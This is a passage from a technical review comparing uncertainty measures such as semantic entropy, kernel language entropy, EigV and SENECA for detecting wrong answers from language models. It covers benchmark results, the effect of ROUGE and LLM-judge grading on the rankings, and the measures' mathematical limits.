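McCabe and Huang prove that the calculation has exactly one fixed point, a value it returns unchanged, for every $v$ in the range they allow. They get $v$ from a separate estimator and never let it fall below 1. With $v = 1$, the fixed point for the 6, 3, 1 split is 0.08, a little less than the Good–Turing value of 0.10. The Chao–Shen formula with a coverage of 0.92 then gives 1.05 nats.

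The difference matters more in extreme cases. The fixed point is always below 1, so SENECA still works when all the answers differ. When all the answers agree, the fixed point is 0 and SENECA gives zero, as DSE does.

McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on 72 artificial distributions whose true entropy is known. They used eight types of distribution, each with nine different numbers of outcomes between 2 and 50. They drew ten samples from each distribution and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the root-mean-squared error in nats for three of the types. In a Zipf distribution, the probability of the $r$-th most common outcome is proportional to $1/r^a$, so a larger $a$ concentrates the probability on fewer outcomes.

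| Distribution | Outcomes | DSE | James–Stein | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 or fewer | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 20 to 50 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | 10 or fewer | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | 20 to 50 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Zipf, exponent 1.5 | 10 or fewer | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Zipf, exponent 1.5 | 20 to 50 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

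When there were more outcomes than samples, SENECA had the lowest average error of eight estimators for all eight types. Its advantage is greatest when the outcomes are equally likely and almost disappears when a few dominate. With ten or fewer outcomes, several corrections do about equally well, including James–Stein, which moves the observed shares closer together.

### Does a more accurate entropy find more errors?

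These gains almost vanish when the task is to detect wrong answers. McCabe and Huang tested the estimators on five language models and six sets of questions. SENECA, Chao–Shen, James–Stein and two other corrections all scored above SE and DSE. Their overall AUROCs were within 0.0006 of one another, although James–Stein's error had been almost three times SENECA's on the uniform distributions with many outcomes. McCabe and Huang point out that error detection is a ranking task and does not strictly test how well a method estimates entropy.

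A correction that raises every score without changing their order does not change the AUROC. There are also few distinct scores to reorder, because DSE and these five corrections use only the cluster sizes, and ten answers can form only 42 combinations of sizes. Two methods that rank these combinations in the same order have the same AUROC on any dataset.

When a correction does change the order, the new one may be worse for finding errors. Compare an even split of 5 and 5 with a split of 8, 1 and 1:

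| Cluster sizes | DSE | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Consider two questions with ten sampled answers each, where the first question's answers split evenly between two meanings and the second's form a cluster of eight and two singletons. Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) rates the first question as slightly more uncertain. The Chao–Shen estimator rates the second as much more uncertain, because the two singletons suggest that there are more meanings not yet sampled. Chao–Shen may well be right about the entropy. But if the user sees an answer from the largest cluster, eight of the ten samples support that answer for the second question and only five for the first. The question with the higher entropy may therefore have the safer answer.

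Even the exact entropy would be an imperfect guide to errors. If a model is asked to name a piece by Beethoven and names a different one each time, its entropy is high, but every answer may be correct.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, found that more accurate counts of meanings did not always come with better error detection. Their estimator, SHADE, combines a refined Good–Turing estimate with a heat kernel like the one in kernel language entropy. They compared each method's count of meanings with the number found in 100 samples, then measured how well the methods' scores detected errors on four datasets.

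| Method | Count error, 5 samples | AUROC, 5 samples | Count error, 10 samples | AUROC, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cluster count | 4.18 | 0.677 | 3.65 | 0.701 |
| Plain entropy | – | 0.671 | – | 0.705 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 0.694 | 3.01 | 0.694 |

With five samples, SHADE is better on both measures. With ten, it still counts meanings more accurately, but the plain entropy and even the plain count detect errors better. The AUROCs call for caution, however, because Pan and colleagues give DSE the same formula as the plain entropy but list it separately, at 0.649 with ten samples. The unexplained gap between those two rows is larger than any difference in the table.

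The hybrid entropy is a partial exception, since it ranked above both DSE and Chao–Shen for error detection in McCabe and colleagues' comparison. When all ten answers fall into one cluster, DSE, Chao–Shen and SENECA are all zero, but EigV is above 1 unless the answers are perfectly similar, so the hybrid can still tell such questions apart. Its advantage may therefore come from the degrees of similarity rather than from a better allowance for unseen meanings.

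Pawar and colleagues, who clustered answers by embedding similarity, did not find that advantage with GPT-5.4. The hybrid entropy and DSE had the same AUROC to three decimals on four of the seven datasets. The hybrid's AUROC was higher by 0.011 and 0.004 on two others and lower by 0.025 on the last, which had only 30 questions.

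## Which measures detect wrong answers best in independent comparisons?

Lin and colleagues' tests favoured their own graph scores, Nikitin and colleagues' favoured their kernel language entropy (KLE), and Qiu and Miikkulainen's favoured their semantic density. Researchers who test their own method choose the models, the datasets and often the settings of competing methods, so others need to check their results. Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 each test several of these measures under the same conditions. Only two of the four teams included a method of their own, and their results are still useful for comparing the older measures with one another.

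### Ranking eleven measures by their wins

McCabe and colleagues compared semantic entropy (SE), discrete semantic entropy (DSE), the cluster count, EigV, KLE and six other measures, including two of their own, the hybrid cluster count and the hybrid entropy. They used the same five small models as in their tests of entropy estimates, and the same four datasets: HotpotQA (7,405 questions), BioASQ (4,719), a random fifth of SQuAD 2.0 (about 2,400) and POTATO (131). Each model gave ten answers per question at temperature 1 and one at 0.1. GPT-4o-mini labelled the low-temperature answer right or wrong by comparing it with reference answers.

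This gives 20 combinations of model and dataset. AUROC depends more on the combination than on the measure, so the researchers compared measures in pairs within each combination. The win rate of EigV over SE, for example, is the share of the 20 combinations in which EigV has the higher AUROC.

Eleven measures form 55 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the results of all the pairs into one ranking. It gives each measure $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that

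$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A measure with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed wins most probable.

A plain win rate counts a lead of 0.001 as much as a lead of 0.1, although the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. McCabe and colleagues therefore replaced each comparison with 100 simulated matches. They calculated a confidence interval for every AUROC. In each match, they drew a random value for each measure from a bell curve of the corresponding width, and the higher value won. If one measure scores 0.80 and another 0.78, each with a margin of error of 0.04, the first wins about 76 of the 100 matches.

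Each strength has its own confidence interval, which gives a range of possible ranks. SE, for example, has a rank interval of 7 to 11, because six measures have strength intervals entirely above its own and none has an interval entirely below. The 95% rank intervals are:

- EigV and KLE: 1 to 3
- hybrid cluster count: 1 to 4
- entropy over word sequences: 3 to 4
- hybrid entropy: 4 to 5
- nearest-neighbour entropy, another graded measure: 6
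- SE, DSE, the plain cluster count, the Good–Turing count and the Chao–Shen entropy: 7 to 11

Both graded measures rank clearly above their counterparts with hard clusters, EigV above the cluster count and KLE above SE. KLE ran with its default settings, so tuning can't explain its rank. EigV also ranks above SE, and neither EigV nor KLE uses token probabilities.

Entropy over word sequences does surprisingly well for a measure that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues had found it far worse than semantic entropy. The advantage of clustering by meaning therefore seems to depend on the test.

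The ranking shows how consistently one measure beats another, but not by how much. Its intervals are probably too narrow, because simulating 100 matches per combination adds no data to the original 20 combinations, which share five models and four datasets.

### Twenty-four black-box methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, by Jiayi Wang and Xu-Yao Zhang, shows the size of the differences more clearly. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods, none of them their own, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. These are the strongest models used in any of the comparisons. They tested each model on 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

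The models reasoned step by step before answering. The sampling-based measures used five answers sampled at temperature 1, and each predicted whether the same low-temperature answer was right. GPT-5.1 judged the answers to the open-ended questions. What Wang and Zhang call semantic entropy is DSE, because it uses cluster frequencies.

Over the 12 combinations with open-ended questions, the average AUROC is 0.761 for DSE, 0.772 for Ecc, 0.776 for EigV, 0.781 for KLE and 0.782 for Deg. Deg, the best graded measure, leads DSE by only about 0.02 on average, but Deg and KLE each beat DSE in 11 of the 12 combinations, EigV in 10 and Ecc in 8.

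The exception for both Deg and KLE is DeepSeek-V3.2 on TriviaQA, where they score 0.719 and 0.718 and DSE scores 0.728. EigV scores highest of the five there, at 0.751. EigV also has the largest lead over DSE of the four graded measures, with 0.764 against 0.708 for GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA.

Differences within a single combination are uncertain, though. GPT-5-mini answers about 88% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, which leaves only about 60 wrong answers. With so few, an AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way. Comparing two measures on the same questions is more precise, but a lead of 0.01 in one combination is still little evidence that one measure is better.

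No method always came first, and the best ones overall also asked the model how confident it was. One of them, VPD (verbalized probability distribution), has the model list several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. Averaged over repeated samples, these probabilities have an AUROC of 0.825. SteerConf reaches 0.826. It asks the same question under prompts that encourage more or less caution, then combines the stated confidence with the agreement between answers.

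Even a single run of VPD scores 0.771, slightly higher than DSE with five samples. These methods use different prompts and sometimes produce different answers, so they don't predict exactly the same errors as the sampling-based measures. But they score 0.04 higher than Deg, which is twice Deg's lead over DSE.

DSE does worse on the multiple-choice questions, with an average AUROC of 0.692. Another method, which has the model argue for every option before stating its confidence, scores 0.858. Wang and Zhang did not test the graph scores or KLE on these questions.

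### Errors beyond short factual answers

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures on a wider range of errors. None of the measures was their own, and they used the implementations in the LM-Polygraph library. The models were Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, all from 2023.

The four tasks define an error differently:

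- **RAGTruth** contains summaries, answers and descriptions that a model wrote from a supplied text. A response is an error if human annotators marked any part of it as conflicting with that text or unsupported by it.
- **PreciseWikiQA** asks short questions based on Wikipedia pages.
- **LongWiki** asks for long answers. A response is an error if it contains too few supported claims or too many unsupported ones.
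- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that don't exist. The model should decline, so going along with the false premise is an error.

Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers in the last three tasks. Each task had about 2,000 test questions, with ten sampled answers per question.

On the short questions with Mistral, the measures rank in the same order as in the other comparisons. SE has an AUROC of 0.74, semantic density 0.79, KLE and Deg 0.80, and EigV 0.81. But the plain cluster count scores 0.78, so most of EigV's lead over SE doesn't come from using degrees of similarity. With the smaller Llama 2, all these measures score between 0.70 and 0.72, and KLE is the lowest. Entropy over word sequences scores within 0.01 of SE for both models.

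These questions were very hard for the models. Mistral answered only 14% of the evaluated questions correctly, and the smaller Llama 2 only 7% (130 questions). The measures were therefore tested on picking out a few right answers among many wrong ones, whereas in normal use most answers would be right.

All the measures are weak on LongWiki. KLE scores 0.58 with both Mistral and the smaller Llama 2, leading SE by 0.05 and 0.07 respectively. The graph scores rise from 0.55–0.57 to 0.61–0.65 when they measure similarity by the absence of contradiction instead of by entailment. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite for short answers. The results probably differ because two long answers can both be correct but cover different facts, in which case neither entails the other.

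On questions about things that don't exist, SE does better than the graded measures. With Mistral it scores 0.66, compared with 0.50 for KLE and 0.57 for Ecc, the best-scoring graph measure. SE's advantage may have more to do with length than with meaning. A model that invents a description tends to write more than one that declines, and counting the tokens in the response also scores 0.66.

The measures fail on RAGTruth. With Mistral, SE has an AUROC of 0.32, and KLE and the three graph scores all have 0.29, so a wrong response usually has a lower uncertainty score than a correct one. Length may again be part of the reason. Longer responses contain errors more often, and an entailment model tends to rate long texts as similar when it compares them whole. The probability that the model assigns to its own response, which needs no extra samples, has an AUROC of 0.76 with Mistral but only 0.53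 with the smaller Llama 2.

Agnimo and colleagues also measured how well rankings of the methods carry over between settings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model and changed the task, the average τ was between 0.09 and 0.13. When they kept the task and changed the model, it was 0.66 for short questions and 0.71 for long answers, but only about 0.3 for the other two tasks. A ranking from one task can therefore be a poor guide to which measure is best for another.

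### Questions about images

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared SE and KLE on models that answer questions about images. They tested twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. They drew ten samples per question, used a language model to judge correctness, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

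The study isn't fully independent. Yarin Gal, a co-author, helped invent both SE and KLE, although this gives him no obvious reason to prefer one to the other. The team also proposes its own method, which chooses a measure based on answer length.

Kernel language entropy (KLE) had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy (SE), by 0.03 on short answers, 0.04 on sentence-length answers and 0.02 on long ones. Both measures used the same samples and the same entailment judgements, so the difference comes from how they turn those judgements into a score. The comparison used a simplified KLE that counts how many of the two directions of entailment hold, without the half credit the original gives to neutral pairs.

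Seifi and colleagues attribute the gain to cases where an entailment model finds many separate meanings. Ten free-form answers fall into five or six clusters on average, and the entropy of that many clusters no longer separates easier questions from harder ones, but the links between clusters still do. On multiple-choice questions, the samples usually form one or two clusters, and SE and KLE give nearly the same result.

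They also measured how many questions a system could answer if it had to keep its error rate at or below 20%. It could answer 41% with SE and 46% with KLE. Given the models' average accuracy of 61%, a perfect ranking would let it answer about 76%, so replacing SE with KLE closes only about a seventh of the gap between SE and a perfect ranking.

### The results side by side

The table gives results for the measures that appear in more than one comparison. All figures are AUROCs except in the first row, which gives rank intervals. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the studies used different questions, models and labels. The rows for Wang and Zhang are averages over their four models, with DSE in the SE column.

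| Study | Setting | Cluster count | SE | EigV | Deg | Ecc | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues | Rank among 11 measures | 7–11 | 7–11 | 1–3 | – | – | 1–3 |
| Wang and Zhang | TriviaQA | – | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| | HotpotQA | – | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| | CoQA | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Short answers, Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
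| | Short answers, Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| | Long answers, Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| | Long answers, Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | Nonexistent things, Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Nonexistent things, Llama 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| | RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
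| | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Seifi and colleagues | Images, short answers | – | 0.73 | – | – | – | 0.76 |
| | Images, sentence-length answers | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | 0.68 |
| | Images, long answers | – | 0.72 | – | – | – | 0.74 |

For ordinary question answering, graded measures usually beat semantic entropy. KLE typically beats it by 0.01 to 0.04, and by at most 0.07. Nikitin and colleagues reported larger gains for the largest Llama 2 model, up to 0.14 on arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy does slightly better on short answers from Llama 2 7B, and much better on questions about things that don't exist.

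No graded measure is clearly best. On short factual questions, EigV, Deg and KLE score within 0.02 of one another in every row. Ecc does as well as they do on CoQA and when the model is Llama 2 7B, but otherwise tends to score slightly lower.

Using token probabilities doesn't make up for semantic entropy's (SE's) hard clusters in the two comparisons that tested this on ordinary question answering with text models. McCabe and colleagues could not distinguish SE's performance from that of DSE or the cluster count. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests on short answers, SE scored slightly lower than the cluster count with both models.

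### Do these results apply to stronger models?

Most of the evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards. The most capable models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, both date from 2025 and are well behind the best current models.

In Wang and Zhang's results, the advantage of graded measures doesn't shrink steadily as models improve. Averaged over the three open-ended datasets, Deg leads DSE by 0.029 with the smallest Qwen3 model, 0.018 with the larger one, 0.008 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.029 with GPT-5-mini. A small lead on similar questions may persist in newer models. But not every refinement keeps its advantage. The hybrid entropy had no clear lead over DSE in Pawar and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4.

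The measures may still become less useful as models improve. Deg's average AUROC falls from 0.798 with the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.746 with GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which makes agreement harder to detect. The drop could also occur because a larger share of a stronger model's errors recur in every sample, so resampling can't reveal them.

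Larger models are better at judging their own answers. In Seifi and colleagues' tests, KLE's AUROC stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 at every model size. The AUROC of P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true, rose from 0.66 with models of 2 billion parameters to 0.75 with those of 26 billion or more. On long answers, P(True) scored 0.76 with these larger models and KLE scored 0.72, although P(True) takes about a fifth as much computation as KLE.

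The change of task is probably a bigger obstacle than the change of model. Frontier models increasingly write code, use tools and do multi-step work, and none of the four comparisons covers such tasks. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests, the rankings for different tasks agreed only weakly on average, so a lead of a few hundredths on trivia questions is weak evidence of which measure would find errors in that kind of work.

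## How much does the ranking depend on how answers are graded?

An AUROC is only as trustworthy as the right-or-wrong labels used to compute it. Human labels are the most reliable, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only six used human labels. The most common alternatives were a language model acting as judge (26 papers) and word overlap with a reference answer (19 papers). Of the 61 papers with automatic labels, only 14 checked them against human ones.

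### Word overlap

The usual overlap score is ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarisation. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision $P$ is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the model's answer. Recall $R$ divides it by the number of words in the reference answer instead. The score combines the two:

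$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A common rule, which Kuhn and colleagues used in 2023, counts an answer as right if its score is above 0.3.

Suppose the reference answer to the Zeus question is "Olympia", and a model replies "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia". One of the reply's ten words matches, so recall is 1, precision is 0.1 and the score is 0.18. The reply is correct but fails the test. When the reference is one word, an $n$-word answer containing that word scores $2/(n+1)$, so every answer of six words or more fails.

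Overlap can also make a wrong answer pass. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model answers "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", and the answer scores 0.5 because half the words match.

Using recall alone would remove the penalty for length, but a reply that named Athens, Sparta and Olympia would then pass too. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*.

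### Language models as judges

A judge model reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Hoche and colleagues, for example, do not ask the judge to work out the correct answer itself. This grading method works well on simple questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% of the sampled answers to questions with a single correct answer.

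Judges can be too strict about extra information, however. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic and human labels for 900 answers. They distinguish faithfulness, which requires the reference to support every claim in the answer, from factual correctness, which only rules out contradictions and false details. "Olympia, in the western Peloponnese" is factually correct, but the reference "Olympia" doesn't support the location. Judges rejected such answers when the prompt required faithfulness. Prompts based on factual correctness brought the labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of judge and answering model.

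A strict judge might even favour semantic entropy (SE) over kernel language entropy (KLE). Extra details raise SE more than KLE, so if the judge wrongly marks answers with such details as incorrect, SE's higher value counts as a correct prediction of error.

Sometimes the reference answer is faulty. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. In one case, the question is what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably "wild cat" with a letter missing.

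### What happened when a judge replaced word overlap

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much the grading method matters by labelling the same answers twice, once by whether their ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The answers came from instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. For each question, each model generated ten answers at temperature 1 and one more at temperature 0.1 for grading.

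The two grading methods gave very different accuracies for the models. On Natural Questions, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% when graded by overlap and 39.0% when graded by the judge, so overlap rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted.

Three people also graded 200 of these Mistral answers. The human verdict matched 40% of the "wrong" labels from overlap and 74% of those from the judge. Both methods detected 96% of the real errors. The researchers deliberately chose many answers on which overlap and the judge disagreed, so these percentages describe difficult cases, not typical ones.

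The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets. The prompts contained no example answers. Perplexity is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words. EigenScore, which is a different measure from EigV, measures how spread out the answers are in the model's internal states.

| Score | Llama, overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
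| SE | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length was the best detector of wrong answers for both models with overlap labels, but it lost its lead with the judge's labels.

Among established methods, perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on Natural Questions. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%.

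SE fared better, with its average AUROC rising slightly for Llama and falling by 0.07 for Mistral. Among the nine scores compared, including three based on length, it moved from fifth place to first with Llama and from fourth to first with Mistral. Overlap labels had therefore made SE look worse relative to the other scores, even with Mistral, where they inflated its AUROC. The paper did not test the graph scores, KLE or semantic density.

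Putting five example answers in the prompt made the models' answers more like the references and generally narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels. SE then averaged 0.742 with the overlap labels and 0.773 with the judge's labels for Llama, and 0.750 and 0.732 for Mistral. But the average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers still reached 0.713 with the judge's labels, only 0.02 below SE. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, so length gives some information about errors, apart from the bias that overlap grading introduces.

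### Random mistakes and shared biases

Labelling mistakes don't always favour one measure over another. Suppose a grader flips each label with probability $p$, regardless of the answer, and there are as many right answers as wrong ones. For a pair with one answer labelled wrong and one labelled right, there are three possibilities:

- With probability $(1-p)^2$, both labels are correct, and the measure orders the pair correctly as often as before.
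- With probability $p^2$, both labels are flipped, so a correct ordering counts as a mistake and vice versa.
- Otherwise, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, so the measure has an even chance of matching the labels.

Adding these up gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + p$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The gap narrows, but the order stays the same. Santilli and colleagues derive a version of this result for unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUROCs then shrink toward 0.5 by a different proportion, but that proportion is still the same for every measure.

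The ranking of measures can change if the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects a measure. For example, answer length could be the uncertainty score for four answers to questions with one-word references. The right answers have 3 and 10 words, and the wrong ones have 2 and 12. Length orders two of the four wrong–right pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If an overlap test then marks the correct ten-word answer wrong, only the three-word answer still counts as right. Two of the three answers marked wrong are longer than it, so the AUROC rises to 0.67, but only because the score and the grader are both biased against long answers.

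Many uncertainty measures have some version of this bias. For instance, measures based on the probability of a whole word sequence tend to give long answers higher uncertainty scores. SE can be affected too. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation between SE and answer length was 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

Across eight measures, four models, four datasets and seven grading rules, Santilli and colleagues found that scores based only on answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when they came from judges. The judges also agreed most closely with human grades on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias in the other labels may explain why plain sequence probability ranked so high in LM-Polygraph's first benchmark.

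### Choosing a grading rule to suit a method

Researchers can make a favoured method look better, intentionally or not, by their choice of grading rule. To measure this effect, Ielanskyi and colleagues recorded how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three on question-answering datasets when they averaged over several judges. They then picked the grading rule that suited each score best.

| Score | In top three, average of judges | In top three, most favourable rule |
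|---|---|---|
| SE with length correction | 56% | 67% |
| SE without length correction | 13% | 33% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |

A favourable grading rule more than tripled perplexity's share. Length-corrected SE already had the highest share with the average of judges, so its share had less room to rise.

Poor grading can also make a good measure rank low. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven measures by human labels, then by automatic labels of varying quality, using four small models and three sets of 100 questions. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the best measure by human labels was semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the given one. This is close to answer-level Deg with contradiction as the comparison. Semantic confidence had an average rank of 1.5 with good graders, 6.0 with middling ones and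 6.3 with poor ones.

Some of that fall could be luck, because a measure that ranks first on only 100 questions often got there partly by chance. But purely random labels would give it an average rank of 4, so a rank of 6 suggests that the graders' mistakes put this measure in particular at a disadvantage.

### Better ways to grade

Ielanskyi and colleagues' simplest remedy is to use several judges and prompts, calculate the AUROC separately with each set of labels, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as KLE's typical lead over SE in independent comparisons. Using four judges roughly halved the deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All their judging cost around $40.

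These figures slightly overstate the problem for comparisons between measures, because changing the judge often moves the scores of two measures in the same direction. Averaging across judges can't remove mistakes they all share, such as those caused by a faulty reference answer.

A second remedy is to use tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. Unit tests can show whether a program works, and simple code can check whether a text meets formal constraints, such as a required word count. Judges would be a poor substitute for these checks, since on the constrained-writing task only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt produced a ranking of the measures at all similar to the one from the exact check.

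Other tests need no correctness labels. Researchers can check whether uncertainty is higher for unanswerable questions, or whether it rises as they shuffle more of the words in a passage the model reads. These tests avoid grading mistakes, but they measure something slightly different, because a model can be uncertain and still answer correctly.

Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest combining results from many tests with the Elo system used in chess, which ranks measures by their pairwise wins, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. A lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. No measure did best on every kind of task, and simple ones were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

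### What this means for semantic density

Semantic density's lead in its original test was measured only with overlap labels. Qiu and Miikkulainen counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, then repeated the comparison with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. Semantic density did best overall at every threshold. Its AUROC generally rose with the threshold, while that of most other methods fell. Qiu and Miikkulainen infer from this that better grading, for instance by a more capable language model, might widen the lead further.

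The check shows that the lead doesn't depend on setting the threshold at 0.3. But a higher threshold makes the test stricter about wording without necessarily making it more accurate. All the thresholds are biased against long answers, and the higher ones are more biased. With a one-word reference, a correct answer can pass with up to 18 words at a threshold of 0.1, two at 0.5 and only one at 0.7.

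This bias could favor semantic density over SE. Suppose most of the reference answers are just "Olympia", and the scored answer adds a true detail. It entails the others, but they don't entail it, so its similarity to them is about 0.75 instead of 1. Semantic density therefore gives it a lower score than the bare answer, and an overlap test may label it wrong, which makes the lower score look justified. SE can't benefit this way because it gives every answer to the question the same score. Deg can benefit, since its entailment-based comparison gives the same pair a similarity of about 0.5. So it is unclear whether overlap labels inflated or reduced semantic density's lead over Deg.

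The damage was probably smaller than in the worst cases from *The Illusion of Progress*, because most answers were probably short. Qiu and Miikkulainen put ten example answers in the prompt for three of their four question-answering datasets and trimmed extra text from the ends of answers.

Qiu and Miikkulainen don't report regrading the same answers by hand or with a validated judge, which would show how much the ranking depends on grading. The closest evidence comes from a test by Agnimo and colleagues, in which a language model graded answers to short questions. With Mistral 7B, semantic density's lead over SE was only a third as large as in the original test, and it had no lead over Deg. The change in grading may not be the only reason, because Agnimo and colleagues' test also used a different model and different questions.

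## Why do different formulas give such similar results?

On short factual questions, EigV, Deg and kernel language entropy (KLE) have AUROCs within 0.02 of one another in independent comparisons. The choice of judge can change an AUROC by more than that. All three measures start from the same similarity matrix. EigV adds up eigenvalues, Deg averages distances and KLE computes an entropy from quantum mechanics, but in simple cases they reduce to closely related functions of the same few numbers.

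### When the answers form clean groups

Suppose $m$ sampled answers fall into $k$ groups, with similarity 1 between answers in the same group and 0 between answers in different groups. Group $i$ has $n_i$ answers, so its share of the samples is $p_i = n_i/m$. With the answers sorted by group, the similarity matrix has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. An $n \times n$ block of ones has one eigenvalue equal to $n$, and the rest are zero.

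**EigV.** The Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue per group, and each of these adds 1 to EigV. Because a block of ones has only one nonzero eigenvalue, the Laplacian's other eigenvalues are all exactly 1 and add nothing:

$$\mathrm{EigV} = k$$

**Ecc.** Any cutoff below 1 keeps exactly the $k$ eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. The $i$-th can be the one with entries of $1/\sqrt{n_i}$ for the answers in group $i$ and 0 for all others. Each eigenvector has length 1, so the squared coordinates of all the answers add up to $k$. Measuring from the average position $\bar{v}$ instead of from zero lowers this total by $m\lVert\bar{v}\rVert^2$. The $i$-th coordinate of $\bar{v}$ is $\sqrt{n_i}/m$, so the reduction is $\sum_i n_i/m = 1$, and

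$$\mathrm{Ecc} = \sqrt{k-1}$$

**Deg.** With clean groups, Deg is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ in meaning, and both come from group $i$ with probability $p_i^2$:

$$\mathrm{Deg} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

**KLE.** After a long diffusion time, heat that starts at one answer has spread evenly over its group and nowhere else. Every entry of the group's block in the heat kernel is then $1/n_i$, including those on the diagonal. The normalisation that Nikitin and colleagues use divides each entry by $m$ times the diagonal value, which leaves $1/m$ throughout the block. The block's only nonzero eigenvalue is therefore $n_i/m = p_i$, and the entropy of the eigenvalues is discrete semantic entropy (DSE):

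$$\mathrm{KLE} \to -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

This last result depends on the normalisation. Dividing the whole heat kernel by its trace would also give a matrix with unit trace, but in the long-time limit each of the $k$ blocks has a trace of 1, so every group would have an eigenvalue of $1/k$, however many answers it contained. The entropy would then be $\ln k$, which depends only on the number of clusters.

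All four results belong to one family. Physicists call it the Tsallis entropy, and it has a single parameter $q$:

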